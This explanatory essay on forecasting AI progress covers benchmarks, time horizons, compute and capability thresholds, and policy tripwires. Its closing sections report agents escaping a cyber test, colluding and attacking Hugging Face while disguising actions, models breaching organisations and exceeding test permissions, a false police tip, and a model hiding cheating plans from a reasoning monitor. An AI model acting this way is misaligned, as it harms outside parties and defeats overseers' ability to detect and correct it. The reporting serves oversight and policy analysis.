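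A second question, about "general AI", sets harder requirements. In the wording that Manifold copied for its own version of the question, the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to unmask it. Longterm Wiki lists the other requirements, which are to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, average 90% on the MMLU test of academic knowledge with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of the coding problems in a set called APPS at the first attempt.

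In early 2020 forecasters expected weakly general AI in about 2051. By July 2023 their forecast was January 2026, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023). The forecast then moved later. The Metaculus median was December 2026 around late 2024, October 2027 a year later and June 2028 in early 2026, then September 2027 by mid-2026. The forecast for general AI moved from April 2030 around early 2025 to June 2033 in October 2025, and then to November 2030. Both questions were still open in mid-2026.

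For about three years, AI improved enormously while the expected date of "weakly general AI" moved further away, probably because the date now depends on the exact wording of the criteria. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four criteria as met, with only the video game left. But he credited three different models, and the question requires a single model to meet all four. The Loebner Prize has lapsed. A limit of ten SAT exams is almost impossible to verify for a model trained on much of the internet, and AI companies have little reason to spend time on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

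Fixed criteria stop anyone from redefining success afterwards, and they make a forecast from 2020 comparable with one from 2026. But the questions can stay open long after AI has passed the milestone they were meant to track. The general question would also stay open if software did every office job in the world but no robot could build the car.

Markers that cover a shorter period need less foresight. For 2026 Cotra named ten tasks in five areas, including video games and mathematics. In each area she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and one that she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). One task was to play Pokémon or a similar game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished *Pokémon Red* for the first time in May, in about 112,000 steps, but judging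 whether that meets the marker still requires deciding how well a typical ten-year-old plays.

### Trends instead of milestones

A trend marker avoids the argument about a single finishing line. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best known, the task time horizon. Its researchers collect software tasks and measure or estimate how long a skilled person would need for each. They then run a model on the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

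probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, not the time the model works. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

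Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours at the end of the year. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low, and guessed that the best model's time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

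She also doubted that METR could measure it. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test was close to saturation, where systems score too high for a test to separate them. Only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of those at least some of the time.

Longer tasks would not completely solve the problem. Cotra observes that a month of programming can often be split into smaller jobs, so a model that can reliably do two weeks' work might manage projects of almost any length. The horizon also varies with the kind of task, so a single figure in hours can mislead anyone who applies it to another kind of work. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research predicted horizons of years or even decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks whose results are easy to check.

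Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, can't saturate. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or at least 64-fold every three years. But compute measures what goes into a model, and better methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute.

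Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests). It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so harder benchmarks can replace old ones that have saturated. "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. The index is useful for tracking whether progress is speeding up but poor for identifying what has changed, because the scores don't show what a model at 174 can do that one at 169 can't.

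### Five domains, and how quickly the readings aged

Sarma and colleagues recommend watching several kinds of evidence at once. They chose five domains, each tied to a question on which forecasters disagree.

| Domain | What to watch | Status given in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on tests that reward reasoning over memory | Level with experts on some tests, well below them on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath |
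| R&D automation | Share of AI research done by AI, and its part in finding new directions | Large reported gains in programming, with people still directing the research |
| Economic utility | Productivity, depth of adoption, national statistics | Some workers more productive, no visible effect on the whole economy |
| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether more spending still brings more ability | Largest runs at $100 million to $1 billion |
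| Sensitive capabilities | Results of security evaluations | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone |

Fluid intelligence bears on whether present methods can lead to general AI, R&D automation bears on whether AI will speed up its own development, and economic utility bears on how long new abilities take to change the economy. These markers are better than a list of impressive feats because readers know which dispute each measurement should help to settle.

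The first row was out of date within months. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, and Sarma and colleagues presented it as a test designed to resist saturation far longer than most. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%.

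Forecasters have made the same mistake before. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and were still doing so in the second year. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best. The domains in the table remain sensible, but its users need to replace the tests and update the last column every few months.

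### AI doing AI research

The row on R&D automation may matter most, because AI that improves AI could speed up every other trend. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project while people keep overall direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. Four mentioned task length as a measure of progress, from the one or two hours of software work that models could then manage to research projects of 40 hours or more.

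Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample is small and people with strong views may be overrepresented. The participants also disagreed about whether automated research would lead to explosive growth, and the university researchers were more sceptical than those at the companies.

"Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. This seems to put OpenAI in the middle of the path the interviewees described, with agents doing substantial pieces of research that people have assigned.

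The percentage is harder to interpret than a test score because the tasks are not fixed. Staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and they will probably choose harder ones as the agents improve, which would hold the percentage down. If they instead learn which tasks the agents do well and assign more of those, the percentage will rise even if the agents don't improve.

Outsiders may also see less as the marker becomes more important. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, mostly to protect their lead or save scarce computing power. Only a fifth expected public release. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to record the share of code and experiments that agents produce, how long the experiments run and how often they fail. They suggest a common format so that companies that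 keep the records private for now could share them with regulators later.

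## What should happen when a marker is reached?

Around 1990 researchers at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which could no longer plan for a single most likely future once the Cold War was ending. The method links each signpost to an assumption in an existing plan, and to something the planner can do about it. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

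1. List the assumptions the plan depends on, including those nobody has written down.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing, so that the plan would have to change if they proved false, and vulnerable, so that some plausible event could overturn them within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts for those assumptions.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, or more likely to fail if its failure would be welcome.
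5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

James Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), gives the example of someone planning a first date on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes dry weather, and a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. The plan also assumes that an unreliable car will get the couple there. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. The planner may never notice another assumption, that the guest likes seafood. Dewar thinks writing down the known assumptions helps mainly because an outsider who reads the list can often spot the missing one.

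A government might plan to test each new AI model when its developer puts it on sale. The plan assumes developers will sell their best models, which many AI researchers doubt. A signpost would be a company using a model internally for six months without releasing it. The government could pass a law giving its testers earlier access (shaping) and train staff to work on the companies' premises (hedging).

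There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues conceded that nothing done in the short term could prove that it does, and proposed to judge it by whether planners found it useful. In late 2000, consultants using the method pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully considered one.

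### Leaving enough time to respond

Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat dealt with timing more explicitly in "Dynamic adaptive policy pathways" (2013), and applied their method to water management in the Netherlands. Planners estimate the conditions under which each policy would stop meeting its goals, and map the other policies they could switch to at that point. A signpost is what planners watch, such as the sea level, and a trigger is the value at which they act.

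The trigger has to come well before the old policy fails, because the new one takes time to put in place. England's Environment Agency, for example, intends to decide by 2040 how to upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier, so that the new defences are working by 2070.

If the danger grows exponentially, the trigger should be at:

trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−L / d)

Suppose some measure of danger doubles every four months and the response takes twelve months to prepare. (These numbers are invented.) The measure will double three times before the response is ready, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level.

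L also has to include the time before anybody notices that the marker has been reached. If testers run the measurement every three months and need another month to analyse it, L could be 16 months, and the trigger falls to one sixteenth of the dangerous level. Growth may also speed up. If the doubling time shrinks to three months and a government acts at one eighth, the measured quantity will reach the dangerous level after nine months, with three months of work still to do.

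But a low trigger causes more false alarms, since the growth may stop long before it becomes dangerous. Hedging actions make a higher trigger possible. If a government has already drafted the law and hired the testers, it may need only four months to respond, so it can wait until the measure reaches half the dangerous level, when the evidence is better.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed the company to testing its models at least every time their effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and to leaving a sixfold safety buffer. Together, these made it unlikely that a model would go from clearly safe to dangerous between two tests.

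### Compute thresholds

The clearest triggers in law are compute thresholds, which are set as an amount of training compute.

| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
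| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish safety information with each new model and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework | Took effect in January 2026 |

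In the EU, passing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses a "systemic risk". The developer can contest it, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. None of the three rules makes a developer stop training or selling a model merely for passing the threshold. This suits a crude marker, because after a false alarm the developer only has to do some extra testing and paperwork.

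A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, using a standard approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is fairly easy for outsiders to verify and tends to rise with a model's abilities, and that a threshold based on it spares small developers from rules meant for large ones. They recommend using compute as a first filter to select the models that regulators should examine more closely. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the most robust signals of AI progress.

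DeepSeek-V3 also illustrates the main objection to compute thresholds, which is that a highly capable model can fall below them. When it came out in December 2024, it rivalled leading American models on many tests, with about a third of the compute that would have triggered the EU's rule. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 after about 27 months. They can save more through distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. They can also let a model work longer on each answer, which uses compute that a training threshold does not count. Sara Hooker concludes in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain,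 and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work well.

Lawmakers have addressed some of this. California counts the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as in the original run, and the European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of parliament. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown have argued that better methods help the biggest developers too, so dangerous abilities should usually appear first in models trained with the most compute. Regulators who watch those models would have some time before smaller developers caught up. This is a good reason to use compute to decide which models to examine first, but it does nothing to stop smaller developers once they catch up. The only real way to account for compute used after training is to test what a model can do when given plenty of it.

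### Capability thresholds

The leading AI companies have adopted safety frameworks triggered by a model's abilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Abilities are a more direct measure of danger than compute, but testing them requires a finished or nearly finished model and a test that people trust.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High", and must also have them during development if the model reaches "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate at that level, and it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had done so.

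OpenAI has since rated two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute supported the rating in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" (December 2026). Both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

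GPT-6.2 Astra was nevertheless publicly available by early December, with safeguards. The framework's 2025 wording would allow this only if OpenAI had decided what Critical safeguards should be and had met that standard, which the company judges for itself. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

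The pace was also a problem for governments. A model had first beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network only in April. A government that used that result as its trigger and needed a year to respond would have been too late.

Companies also have to decide what to do when a test is inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. Acting when danger cannot be ruled out in effect lowers the trigger, and the company accepted the risk of a false alarm.

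### Should the response be automatic?

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either event should make governments reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress. But they advise against letting markers set off a response automatically, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about what they mean when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They add that AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

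Supporters of tripwires could reply that policy didn't change because nobody had promised to change it. Holden Karnofsky argues for such promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who disagree about how soon a dangerous ability will arrive may still agree on what to do if it does. A prior commitment also makes it harder for a company to find excuses when it has a product to sell. In Korea in 1950, leaders had a warning and were free to decide how to respond, but they failed to act on the warning.

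One of the two examples in the RAND report shows how hard it is to write a good tripwire. "More than half of AI research" could mean more than half of the tasks, the hours or the important ideas. OpenAI's November figure of 46% doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because its staff choose the tasks. If a halt in development depended on such a number, companies would have a strong incentive to choose the definition that kept it low.

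How automatic a response should be therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Notifying a regulator unnecessarily does little harm, so a law can require notification as soon as a threshold is passed. A halt is far more disruptive, and few governments would accept an automatic one based on a disputed measurement. They could instead make a review automatic, with a deadline and a named official who must publish reasons for any decision not to act.

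The type of evidence that triggers a response should also depend on the danger. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what a model can do, since a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses are visible, but governments need years to build the programmes, so they have to start before then.

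### Warning shots

A warning shot can persuade people more than a test score because something has gone wrong, but only if they hear about it. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US government then set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, which NASA has run since 1976.

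In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate, calls the incident "a major warning shot" in *the hugging face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She had expected to find a few agents acting separately, but about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were looking for ways to fool the program that scored their test. In about 7% of the records the investigators studied, an agent had disguised what it was doing.

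Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She later expanded the post to explain this impression. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, and that a takeover could plausibly grow from there.

The attack did prompt others to look for similar incidents. Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026). That search missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, in January, that the company discovered only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as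 serious.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond what its testers allowed, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice in cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or pausing some work, "but neither is stopping".

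Later warning shots may be harder to see. Cotra points out that the agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, and that agents trying to deceive human investigators could better hide what they did. Companies could also play down what they find, and outsiders have limited means of checking. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, reports that three external investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

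A smaller incident took Anthropic more than two months to detect. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and Claude used it to tell the police that it might have seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not noticed the tip either, because their system had marked it as spam.

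Detection took 72 days, and notification took about nine or ten more. A danger that doubled every four months would have grown by half before anyone noticed. A reporting deadline like California's would not have helped, because it runs from the discovery of an incident and this one was probably too minor to qualify.

Anthropic thought Claude had only been producing sample text, while the police stressed that Claude had presented something it had made up as a witness's account. The tip is weak evidence that Claude was trying to deceive anyone. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, and a harmless model with those instructions might have done the same. The tip is much better evidence that Anthropic's monitoring was inadequate.

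The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude had exploited a software flaw on an outside server or got around a fee for data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less serious than the earlier break-ins. That may well be right, but people who compare each incident with the worst one can get used to frequent smaller ones. Counting how often they happen would help, as the institute did with its nine runs in 43.

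Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also began moving its internal agents to more tightly contained systems, changed its training, and built a tool that blocked every case in the report. The tool's result is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight group, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification, Bot Mutiny reported.

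Changing the training can also make matters worse. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its plans. A company that responds to a warning shot this way could remove the marker without removing the danger.
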